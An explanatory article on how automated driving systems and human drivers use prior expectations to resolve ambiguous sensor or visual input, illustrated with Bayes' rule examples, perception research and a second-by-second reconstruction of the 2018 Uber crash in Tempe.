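# How driving systems resolve ambiguous sensor input, and when their priors cause crashes

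## How a driving system decides what its sensors are showing

In March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

A driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car. The software uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to form an interpretation, which is a complete account of what is on the road, where it is and where it is going. Often the input is ambiguous, meaning that the measurements fit two or more interpretations about equally well. The software can then choose between them only by using information it had before the measurements arrived. Statisticians call the probability of each interpretation before the current data a prior. Driving systems get their priors from training examples, stored maps and rules that engineers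 wrote. Crash investigators rarely use the word. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, wrote about rules, maps and thresholds, and calling these priors is an inference from its report.

Driving systems come in two kinds. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it and remains responsible. One example is Autopilot, which Tesla offers for use with "a fully attentive driver". An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which use such a system, had covered more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

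### What each sensor measures and leaves open

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. It is better than radar or lidar at telling a cyclist from a mailbox, but a single image contains no distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how these sensors fail, lists geometric estimation as the camera's only way to measure depth. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres fills as many rows of pixels as an adult 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres. At dusk the two silhouettes can look much alike. At 45 mph, the car would reach the child in one second and the adult in a second and a half.

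If a pedestrian's feet are in view, software can work out how far away the pedestrian is by using the point where the feet touch the road. This calculation assumes that the road is flat, which is itself a prior. Neural networks that estimate depth from one image rely on similar regularities, such as the usual size of people and the way lanes narrow with distance. *Structure-Aware Radar-Camera Depth Estimation* (2025) calls these the camera's "scene priors" and combines them with radar, which measures distance directly.

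Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. The delay gives distance, the change in frequency gives speed towards or away from the car, and the antennas give a rough direction. Darkness and fog have little effect on it, but the echo carries almost no information about shape, which leaves an object's type and height uncertain. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company blog post about braking on radar alone, describes an everyday example, an overhead road sign beyond a rise. The sign's echo looks like that of an obstacle on a collision course, neither the navigation data nor the GPS height is accurate enough to show whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope of the road changes it is too late to brake. The strength of an echo is also a poor guide to size, because the concave bottom of a soda can may return as strong an echo as a large obstacle, while a person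 appears partly translucent. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists false detections on metal and weak reflections from pedestrians as weaknesses of radar.

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. Each pulse gives the distance to one point, and together the points trace an outline in three dimensions. Suppose a dozen points, spanning about the height and width of a person, appear at the end of a driveway. They could be a neighbour waiting to cross or a wheeled trash bin with a bag on top. The points give the object's position accurately, but not its type. Its speed is also unknown at first, because an ordinary lidar has to scan an object at least twice before the software can tell whether it moved. The Tempe log lists the lidar's first detection of the woman as an unknown object whose velocity the system could not determine. Some lidars instead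 measure speed at once, from a shift in the light's frequency. Fog, rain and surfaces that absorb laser light weaken the return, as Possenti and colleagues note, so a missing point may mean either that nothing is there or that an object returned too little light to detect.

Engineers close many of these gaps with sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Cameras are good at identifying an object's type, lidar at locating it and radar at measuring its speed, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods, recommends combining them for that reason. A fusion system must also decide whether a radar echo, a cluster of laser points and a patch of pixels come from the same object. The Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car in Tempe settled such questions by ranking its sensors in order of priority and giving newer observations priority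 over older ones.

### From a detection to a plan

Uber's software used the older, modular design, in which separate programs process the data in stages. It makes a good example because the NTSB documented its rules in unusual detail. Suppose the software encounters a man carrying a wooden ladder who steps off the curb in the middle of a block.

The software first has to detect the man. Sensors constantly pick up weak signals from dust, spray and stray reflections, so engineers set a threshold for which signals count as an object. By default, the software treats space with no detection as empty, and the car may drive through it. This prior is usually correct, but sensors can miss things. Wood is "almost as transparent as glass to radar", according to Tesla's post, so the ladder barely registers, and a parked van could hide the man from every sensor on the car.

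Classification then assigns the detected object to a type. Uber's system had vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant an unknown object. That list is a prior, since the system cannot assign a type that is missing from it. A trained classifier is also biased towards shapes that were common in its training examples. A man with a ladder across his shoulder is wide like a vehicle and walks like a pedestrian, and few training sets contain many examples like this.

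Meanwhile the software is tracking him, which means linking detections over time into one object with a position and a velocity. Tracking relies on the assumption that objects move smoothly. A person walks at about 1.4 metres a second, so he moves 14 centimetres between two snapshots a tenth of a second apart. The software adds a new detection close to that spot to his track, but starts a track for a new object if the detection is three metres away. A track holds information that no single snapshot has. Tesla said it compared successive radar frames because it is hard to tell from one frame whether an object is moving or stationary, or whether it is real or a spurious reflection.

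The next step is motion prediction, which forecasts where the object will go in the coming seconds. Uber's engineers had written the priors for this step explicitly. The software combined an object's tracking history with what the NTSB calls its "typical goal", which depended on the object's type. Vehicles and bicycles in a travel lane got the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. An object in the "other" category got no goal, and the software treated its current location as fixed. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk, although the software could forecast a midblock crossing from their measured velocity as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a shorter factual account of the same system, describes classification as the basis for estimating an object's "probable path and intention". The software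 would therefore predict that the man with the ladder will move down the lane if it labels him a vehicle, stay where he is if it labels him "other", and cross in front of the car only if it labels him a pedestrian.

Those goals come partly from the map. Uber's cars could drive themselves only on routes that the company had already mapped, including the curbs, lane markings, signals, signs and buildings. The map also showed the direction of traffic in each lane. A map can also include priors about individual objects. In a 2016 post, Tesla described a plan to deal with overhead signs by having its cars record every stationary radar object they passed. If several cars drove safely past an object, the company would add it to a "geocoded whitelist" of things not to brake for. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would behave no differently at first, while the fleet collected data. The plan is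 sensible because a bridge that was harmless yesterday is almost certainly harmless today. But Tesla's post doesn't explain how a car would handle a truck stalled under that bridge, where the truck's echo would come from nearly the same place as the bridge's.

Planning, the last stage, picks the car's path and speed. Uber's software started with the mapped route and changed it when an object's predicted path crossed it, so the car carried on by default. The software generated several possible paths for each object, but all of them assumed the object's current classification (some planners carry several interpretations forward instead). With a single classification, an early label determines the prior for every later stage. If a pedestrian is labeled a parked object, nothing in the resulting forecast would make the planner slow down for him.

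### The same priors inside a trained network

Developers have since moved towards end-to-end models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, defines these as single neural networks that turn sensor data into driving actions or a planned path, whereas modular systems separate perception, prediction and planning. One reason for the move is that the number of possible road situations is unlimited, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), so nobody can write a rule for each one. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave another reason, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*: "codifying human values was really difficult."

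Training adjusts the network's weights, the many internal numbers that determine its output, until its planned path comes close to what drivers did in recorded data. Those drivers seldom met pedestrians away from crosswalks and seldom slowed there, so the network behaves much as if it contained a statement that pedestrians are rare in those places, although no weight represents one. In the same way, it can learn lane directions, ordinary walking speeds and the fact that most road surfaces are empty. Engineers can no longer read the prior in a file and have to infer it from the network's behaviour.

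*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six openly available vision-language models, networks that answer questions about images. Each model answered yes-or-no driving questions, once with a road image and once with a blank one. The models often gave confident driving advice for the blank image. One model, Moondream, answered 80% of questions correctly on night scenes and 37% on clear days, which fits a habit of recommending headlights and lower speed whatever the image shows. When the researchers turned clear scenes into fog, rain or snow, the models changed their answers in 29% of cases on average. Not every answer should change with the weather, so it is not obvious how high that figure should be. The models are also small and general, and none of them drives a car. The experiment shows that a model's weights can hold priors strong enough to produce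 an answer without any evidence from the image, but it does not measure how often this happens in vehicles on the road.

Planners built for driving have a related weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CADET* that a planner trained by imitation may learn to slow near a particular building because the recorded drivers often slowed there. They audited one published planner, SparseDrive, by removing one object at a time from its internal list and measuring how far the planned path shifted. Objects that could physically matter had on average 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not, but in single frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as far as a real hazard did. The usual test scores, which compare the planned path with the one a human drove, would not have revealed this. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scores hardly changed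 when researchers removed the perception input, because the car's own speed and heading are enough to predict most of its path over the next few seconds.

Some designs keep part of the prior accessible to engineers. *PriorEye* (2026) stores location-based visual information outside the weights and retrieves it for the road ahead. It scored about 49 on a composite driving measure with those priors and 45.5 without them. Without onboard perception, its score fell to 22.0, so the stored information helps slightly but cannot replace onboard perception. Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps separate components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into a set of objects, alongside a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. A third component combines their outputs to choose the driving action.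 Waymo (2026) restated the design in August. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single undivided network is "wildly inadequate" for reaching full autonomy safely and at scale. According to the same article, separate components are also easier to validate because engineers can check the object list by itself.

### Combining a prior with the data

The rule for combining a prior with new data is Bayes' rule, and it applies whether the prior sits in a map, a rule or a set of weights. The result is the posterior, the probability of an interpretation after the prior has met the present data. Written for a pedestrian and a faint sensor return, with the vertical bar meaning "given", it reads:

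P(pedestrian | return) = P(return | pedestrian) × P(pedestrian) ÷ P(return)

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from a real vehicle. Suppose the sensors produce a certain faint return 80% of the time when a pedestrian is crossing, and 0.4% of the time when nobody is, because of clutter. The return is then 200 times more likely if a pedestrian is crossing, which is strong evidence but not proof.

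On a road far from any crosswalk, the prior for a crossing pedestrian might be 0.1%. Out of 100,000 moments there, somebody is crossing in 100, and 80 of those produce the return. Nobody is crossing in the other 99,900, but clutter produces the return in about 400 of them. A pedestrian therefore accounts for 80 of roughly 480 returns, so the posterior is about 17% and "no pedestrian" is the more likely label.

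Now consider the same car at a crosswalk where the prior is 5%. Of 100,000 moments, 5,000 have a pedestrian and give 4,000 returns, while the remaining 95,000 give 380. The posterior is about 91%, and "pedestrian" is the likelier label. The sensor data is identical in both places, so the label changes only because the prior does. With this return, "pedestrian" becomes the likelier label once the prior passes about 0.5%.

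A second return of the same strength would raise the 17% to about 98% if the errors in the two snapshots were independent, but usually they are not. A shrub that looks like a person in one snapshot tends to look like one a tenth of a second later, so software that treats the two snapshots as independent evidence calculates a probability that is far too high.

### The likeliest label and the best action

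At a posterior of 17%, the car should brake even though "no pedestrian" is the more likely label, because hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping needlessly. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, a needless stop has a loss of 1, and braking prevents the collision. If p is the probability that a pedestrian is there, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000 × p, and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. Braking has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At 17%, the expected loss is about 170 for driving on and 0.83 for braking.

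Choosing the most likely label minimizes the number of wrong labels, but it treats every error as equally bad. Choosing the best action requires weighing each error by its consequences. The two methods always agree only if braking for nothing is as bad as failing to brake for a pedestrian, which would put the braking threshold at a 50% chance of a pedestrian. If the perception system estimates a 17% chance but passes on only the label "no pedestrian," the planner can't weigh that chance against the harm of a collision.

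The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. A needless stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, so a penalty of 1 may be too low, but even with a penalty of 10 the threshold for stopping is only about 1%. In the 17% case, driving on would be the better choice only if a needless stop were more than a fifth as bad as running somebody over.

A low threshold also produces false alarms, which are reports of hazards that do not exist. Braking for one is called phantom braking. At the crosswalk in the example, the probability of a pedestrian is still about 1% when the sensors return nothing. That is above the threshold, so a car that could only drive at full speed or stop completely would halt at every crosswalk. Real cars can slow down instead. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations),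 limits both missed pedestrians and false alarms in cars and light trucks built from September 2029. In its tests, a car must stop short of a pedestrian mannequin without the driver's help. It must also drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and through a gap between two parked cars, without adding braking of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) or more.

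A driver assistance system can require more certainty before braking if a human driver is also watching the road. Suppose an attentive driver would catch 99 of every 100 hazards that the system ignored. A pedestrian missed by the software then costs 10 on average instead of 1,000, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If the driver would catch 999 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and acting on the most likely label becomes defensible. Similar reasoning probably lies behind Tesla's 2016 plan to brake at full strength only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. Taken literally, the two-cost formula would justify that threshold only if a needless emergency stop were about 10,000 times worse than a missed collision, which no one believes. But Tesla's cars had a driver who was supposed to brake anyway, and the plan allowed milder braking at lower confidence.

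Uber relied on a person in the same way, although its car was meant to drive itself. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because the company feared false alarms, and the operator in the driver's seat was the main safeguard during that second. Engineers who set a threshold this high are assuming that somebody is watching the road. When the driver looks away, the loss from a miss returns to 1,000, but the software's threshold does not change.

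## How human drivers fill in what they cannot see

The light that reaches a driver's eye is as ambiguous as a camera image, and people also use expectations, or priors, to interpret it. Psychologists can't observe these priors directly, so they infer them from mistakes. If people always misjudge a display in the same direction, that direction is a clue to what they expected.

### A prior for slow motion

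A moving edge seen through a small window reveals only the part of its movement at right angles to the edge, so many combinations of speed and direction fit the same image. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, proposed that people resolve this by assuming that slow movements are more common than fast ones. They wrote the prior as a bell curve centred on zero, where v is speed and σp sets how quickly the probability falls as speed rises:

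P(v) ∝ exp(−v² ÷ 2σp²)

They also assumed that noise of a fixed size, σ, disturbs every measurement of brightness. Bayes' rule then gives a best guess. For a pattern moving along a single line, their equation reduces to:

estimated speed = true speed × C ÷ (C + σ²/σp²)

C is the sum of the squared brightness gradients in the image, so it grows with the square of the contrast. Suppose C is nine times as large as σ²/σp². The estimate is then 90% of the true speed. If the contrast drops to a third, C drops to a ninth and equals σ²/σp², so the pattern seems to move at half its true speed. With no contrast, only the prior is left, and the best guess is that nothing is moving.

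People do see low-contrast patterns as slower. Weiss and colleagues also showed three people a faint rhombus that moved horizontally, and asked them to mark its direction with a mouse cursor. A fat rhombus seemed to move roughly horizontally, but a thin one seemed to move diagonally. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so a slower diagonal movement fits them almost as well as the true one, and the prior favors the slower movement. The model reproduced the gradual shift from horizontal to diagonal as the rhombus got thinner.

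Still, Weiss and colleagues admit that they had no direct evidence for the prior. They chose its shape, tuned one free parameter by hand for each experiment, and needed an extra step to match how strongly contrast affects apparent speed. Their work shows that a slow-speed prior is enough to produce these illusions, but not that the brain stores one.

### Two experiments on fog, two answers

Fog lowers contrast, so the theory seems to predict that drivers in fog will feel they are moving more slowly than they are and speed up. *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle, 1998) reported this effect. The Independent's *Fog fools drivers into going faster* (1998) describes the two tests: people watching a simulated road judged the landscape to be moving more slowly in misty and foggy scenes, and people asked to hold set speeds on a winding road drove faster as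 the simulated fog thickened.

*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) criticized such simulations for lowering the contrast of everything equally. Real fog leaves the road beside the car fairly clear and hides the road far ahead. *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* (Culham, 2012) likened the uniform version to looking through "a fogged up windshield". Pretto and colleagues simulated both kinds of fog in a wide-screen simulator and matched them for overall contrast. Twelve experienced drivers compared pairs of moving scenes and judged which was faster. Ten others tried to drive at learned speeds without a speedometer. The table gives averages over three target speeds (40, 60 and 90 km/h).

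| Visibility | Speed that looked as fast as a clear scene at 65 km/h | Speed people drove |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 55 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Severe fog | 42 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Moderate uniform loss | 96 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Severe uniform loss | 95 km/h | 101 km/h |

Realistic fog made the scene look faster, and people slowed down. A uniform loss of contrast made it look slower, and people sped up, as in a 1998 study. The team also simulated an "anti-fog" that hid the nearby road and left the distance clear. Ten more drivers drove at 68 km/h in clear conditions, 104 km/h in anti-fog and 53 km/h in ordinary fog.

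Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to where in the visual field the contrast remains. The nearby road streams quickly past the edges of a driver's view, while the distant road in the centre hardly moves. Fog mostly obscures the distant road, leaving the faster motion visible. This is compatible with a prior for slow speeds, but it rules out the simple prediction that lower contrast always makes motion look slower. Weiss and colleagues had modelled a single flat pattern moving in one direction, whereas the road seen from a moving car moves at different speeds and in different directions across the driver's view.

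The simulated road was bare, with grass on both sides and no landmarks, and the drivers overshot their targets even in clear conditions (85 km/h against an average target of 63). The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the speeds themselves. Rosey, Aillerie and colleagues also found slowing when 33 people drove a simulator in which fog cut visibility to 60 and then 30 metres. In *Effects of reduced contrast on the perception and control of speed*, Carberry, Wood and Owens (2010) put 14 drivers on a real closed road with contrast-reducing filters, and they drove more slowly too. Both sides have trouble explaining that last result, since filters on the windows are closer to uniform contrast loss than to fog. The claim that fog tricks drivers into speeding is now weak, but why they slow is still partly unknown.

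Drivers who slow down in fog can still follow too closely to stop in time. Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012), in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, cite motorway measurements at a visibility of 150 metres. About 30% of vehicles followed within two seconds of the one ahead, some 2.5 times the share in clear weather. In their own experiment, 27 people steered a simulated car while a controller held it at seven distances behind another car, from 6 to 161 metres. In fog, the lead car disappeared at about 35 metres. The drivers reported more risk and made more steering corrections when they couldn't see it. Drivers in fog may therefore follow closely because the car ahead shows them where the road goes.

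### Looking without seeing

Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle and crash often say they looked and the road was clear. Researchers call these "looked but failed to see" crashes. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles* (2018), Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern showed 56 people photographs taken from a driver's seat and asked whether each scene was safe. The last photograph contained an unexpected motorcycle or taxi. Of those shown the motorcycle, 65% didn't notice it, compared with 31% of those shown the taxi.

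Drivers may overlook approaching motorcycles partly because they expect cars, which most of them meet far more often. Motorcycles are also narrower, which makes their approach harder to see. A driver notices an approaching vehicle partly by looming, the rate at which its image grows, which is roughly the vehicle's width times its speed divided by the square of its distance. If a driver can see growth only above 0.005 radians a second, the growth of a car 1.8 metres wide approaching at 15 metres a second becomes visible at 73 metres, and that of a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide at the same speed becomes visible at 49 metres. The driver then has 1.6 seconds less to notice the motorcycle, even if he expects motorcycles as much as cars.

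To separate the effect of rarity from that of size, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often an object appeared without changing how it looked. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed about 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) replied that many such misses happen when people who are used to pressing "no" press it by mistake, and most disappeared when people could correct their last answer. That objection matters less for driving, because a driver who has pulled out can't take it back.

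*Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014) tested whether drivers detect a type of vehicle sooner when it is common. Forty people drove in a simulator and reported the motorcycles and buses they saw. For half of them, motorcycles were common and buses rare, and for the other half it was the reverse. Drivers detected each type sooner when it was common. The motorcycles looked the same to both groups, so their size can't explain the difference. The experiment supports the idea that people see things sooner when they expect them, though these drivers knew they were looking for motorcycles and buses, and a driver at a junction may not be.

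### Braking when the expectation breaks

Expectation also affects how soon a driver reacts to something in plain view. Traditional studies treat reaction time as a property of the person, with a standard value such as 1.25 seconds for another car's brake lights. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo argue that this can't work in traffic, because it is often unclear when to start timing. For example, a car on a side road may be visible for ten seconds before it fails to stop. In their account, described by Waymo (2022), a driver brakes or swerves when events violate his initial expectations. Timing starts at the first surprising evidence, and the driver responds once enough of it has accumulated.

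The Waymo researchers tested this on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, taken from recordings of ordinary Americans driving their own routes. All the drivers were sober, awake and looking ahead. For each event, two people marked the first surprising evidence, such as brake lights on an empty road, and the moment when looming made it certain that the gap was closing. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted the data:

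response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.55. But the same line explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies that the researchers had not used to fit it. Those averages ran from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, too wide a range for any single standard value to cover.

The formula shows how a wrong belief can cause a crash even when the driver is attentive. A driver at 30 metres a second (67 mph) approaches a car stopped in the lane and assumes that it is moving with the traffic. Without hazard lights or other cues, looming becomes visible at about 104 metres and reaches the researchers' threshold for certainty (0.05 radians a second) at 33 metres. The ramp-up time is 2.4 seconds, so the driver starts braking about 1.7 seconds after looming becomes visible, with 52 metres left. Hard braking at 8 metres per second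 squared needs 56 metres, so he hits the car. A driver who knew from 300 metres back that the car was stopped would have had no difficulty avoiding it.

The more strongly a driver holds a wrong belief, the longer it takes to overturn. Suppose every tenth of a second of evidence doubles the odds that the car ahead has stopped. A driver who began at odds of 1 in 1,000 needs a second to reach even odds, and one who began at 1 in 100,000 needs 1.7 seconds. Real evidence arrives less regularly, and the Waymo researchers don't insist that drivers calculate with Bayes' rule. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) measures surprise by comparing what road users do with the predictions of a learned model, and proposes using the measure inside an automated driving system as well.

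*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from when drivers respond to what they do in response. Its simulated driver predicts several paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that obey the rules of the road. If it gave serious weight to every physically possible path, it would swerve away from cars that were just in the next lane. When the other vehicle breaks a rule, the simulated driver stops assuming that the vehicle will obey the rules, and surprise builds up until it crosses a threshold and triggers a new plan.

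The team set the model's parameters by hand to fit how people brake behind a slowing car and how they react to an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. They then ran the model unchanged on a third situation, in which a car on a side road failed to yield, and they report that it reproduced the timing and choice of manoeuvre of drivers in a simulator. That is good evidence that the model generalises, at least to another emergency of a similar kind. Waymo (2026) has a stake in the model, since it now judges its own cars against a version of it as its benchmark for a careful, competent human driver.

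### Slowing down to find out

In the 1960s, John Senders and colleagues studied non-emergency driving with a helmet whose visor blocked the driver's view at intervals. Drivers slowed down when the experimenters lengthened the blind periods. When the experimenters fixed the speed and let drivers open the visor themselves, drivers opened it sooner at higher speeds. Senders explained both results by proposing that uncertainty builds up while drivers can't see, and that they act to keep it within bounds.

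Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, formalised this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For a plan π, that quantity is:

G(π) = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when it should lead to what the driver wants, such as keeping up speed and not hitting anybody. Its epistemic value is the information the driver expects to gain from it. Both values are in the same units, so the driver can give up some progress for a better view.

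The researchers simulated a driver passing an object that might hide a pedestrian, on a road with a limit of 10 metres a second. When they set the driver's estimate of the chance of a pedestrian to 20%, the driver slowed until the hidden area came into view and then sped up. When they also let the driver move sideways, the driver shifted left, saw behind the object about a second earlier and lost less speed. When they set the estimate to zero, the driver passed at full speed without moving over, although the true chance of a pedestrian was still 20%.

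The last result follows from how much information a look provides. At a belief of 20%, a clear look behind the object would provide 0.72 bits on average (one bit is the answer to an even yes-or-no question), but at a belief of zero it would provide none. A driver who is wrongly certain that nothing is there therefore has no reason to slow down or to check. Engström and colleagues compare this driver to a novice who hasn't yet learned where pedestrians come from. These are simulations, and the researchers chose the preferences, so they show that one principle can generate the behaviour but not that drivers' brains follow it. The behaviour itself has better support, from Senders's visor and from later studies in which drivers took shorter glances away from the road in curves.

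### Whether human driving proves that eyes are enough

Makers of camera-only systems often point out that people drive with two eyes and no lidar. Human drivers do show that visible light, combined with good priors, carries enough information to drive at human levels of safety on most roads most of the time, so driving without lidar is possible.

The argument is much weaker as evidence about a particular car. Human drivers also get better evidence by slowing down, looking again and moving over for a better view. A car that copied their expectations but held its speed when the image got worse would be using only part of their method. A car with cameras can also slow down, look again and move over, and several cameras can watch all directions at once without getting distracted. But the argument doesn't prove that the software's priors are as good as a person's, or that the software can detect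 when those priors are unreliable.

Whether cameras are enough also depends on the standard they have to meet. Human drivers miss motorcycles, and Saffarian and colleagues cite an estimate of 355 fatal crashes a year in fog in the United States. A camera system that matched people exactly would have those crashes too. In thick fog, the missing information never reaches the eye or the camera, so a better prior can only improve the guess about what is there. Radar could still detect a stopped car, but a driver relying on sight has to slow down until he can stop within the distance he can see.

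## Crashes in which the car detected the object and misread it

In the crashes below, the car's sensors usually detected the object, often with time to spare, but the software misjudged its type, motion or importance. In thick fog, by contrast, the data that would reveal a hazard may never reach the car. For most of the crashes in this section, the only detailed account comes from the company that built the car. The exception is the 2018 crash in Tempe, which the NTSB investigated using the car's log.

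### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car was driving north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane at about 44 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The table is based on the NTSB's published log.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
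|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
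| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The seemingly erratic predictions follow from two rules. The software assigned each type of object a typical goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was normally to stay in its lane. It also stopped using an object's earlier positions to forecast its path whenever the object's label changed, so each new label for the woman discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had a little position history again, but it also applied the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

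According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Based on the lane widths in the same report, that lane began about 20 feet from the curb, so she had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace. At that pace she would enter the car's lane 2.3 seconds later and leave it after 4.6 seconds, and the car would reach the same spot after 3.9 seconds. The positions are rounded, so this calculation is rough, but it forecasts a collision using only two positions and the time between them. The software had both positions but had discarded the link between them.

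The expectation that an object in a traffic lane is a vehicle was statistically sound. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound road. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along a 500-foot stretch of it, and a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. Vehicles outnumbered pedestrians by more than 250 to 1. But Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing midblock. The company trained its operators to expect this, but its software could not assign an object the goal of crossing midblock.

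Why the software never chose the label "pedestrian" is less clear. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Elsewhere it writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. If her location affected the label, the map supplied a prior about what the object was. Her location may instead have affected only the forecast of her movement, in which case the label failed for some other reason, perhaps because a person walking beside a bicycle doesn't look like a typical pedestrian or a typical cyclist.

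Darkness explains little of this. The woman appears in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had detected her long before that. Four days later, police drove the same car under the same lighting towards an officer who stood at the roadside in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have had to be closer to notice the woman.

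### Whether the car could have stopped

The software first labelled the woman a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB did not calculate whether the car could still have stopped at that point within its own braking limits, so the estimate below uses the agency's figures but is not one of its findings.

The car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres a second. At that speed, 2.6 seconds corresponds to about 52 metres. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Full braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. The stopping distance has two parts:

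distance while braking builds up = 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 26 m

distance at full braking, from the remaining 15 m/s = 15² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 m

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At a constant speed it would have had about 52 metres, but it was beginning to slow for a planned right turn, so the true distance was a little shorter. Counting forward from the NTSB's statement that the car was 243 feet from the impact point at 3.9 seconds gives about 48 metres, which leaves 6 metres to spare, or about a third of a second of travel. The car could therefore have stopped at 2.6 seconds only if it had reacted almost at once, while at 3.9 seconds it had more than 30 metres to spare. The sensors detected the woman from far enough away, but the software did not predict that she would cross.

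At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the label back to "other", the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, into that path. By 1.2 seconds the path no longer worked, and the software declared an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking beyond either of the two limits.

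The software then suppressed braking for one second, Uber's precaution against false alarms, without alerting the operator when that second began. When it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

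Removing the suppressed second alone would have changed little, though people often single it out as the fatal design choice. About 22 metres remained when the suppression began. If the car had started braking immediately, with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at an estimated 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which is much more survivable. Because of the earlier wrong forecasts, the car had already covered most of the distance available for braking by 1.2 seconds before impact.

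### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The investigators said an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

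The NTSB also held Uber partly responsible, citing poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. In autumn 2017 Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The other contributing factors the NTSB named were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

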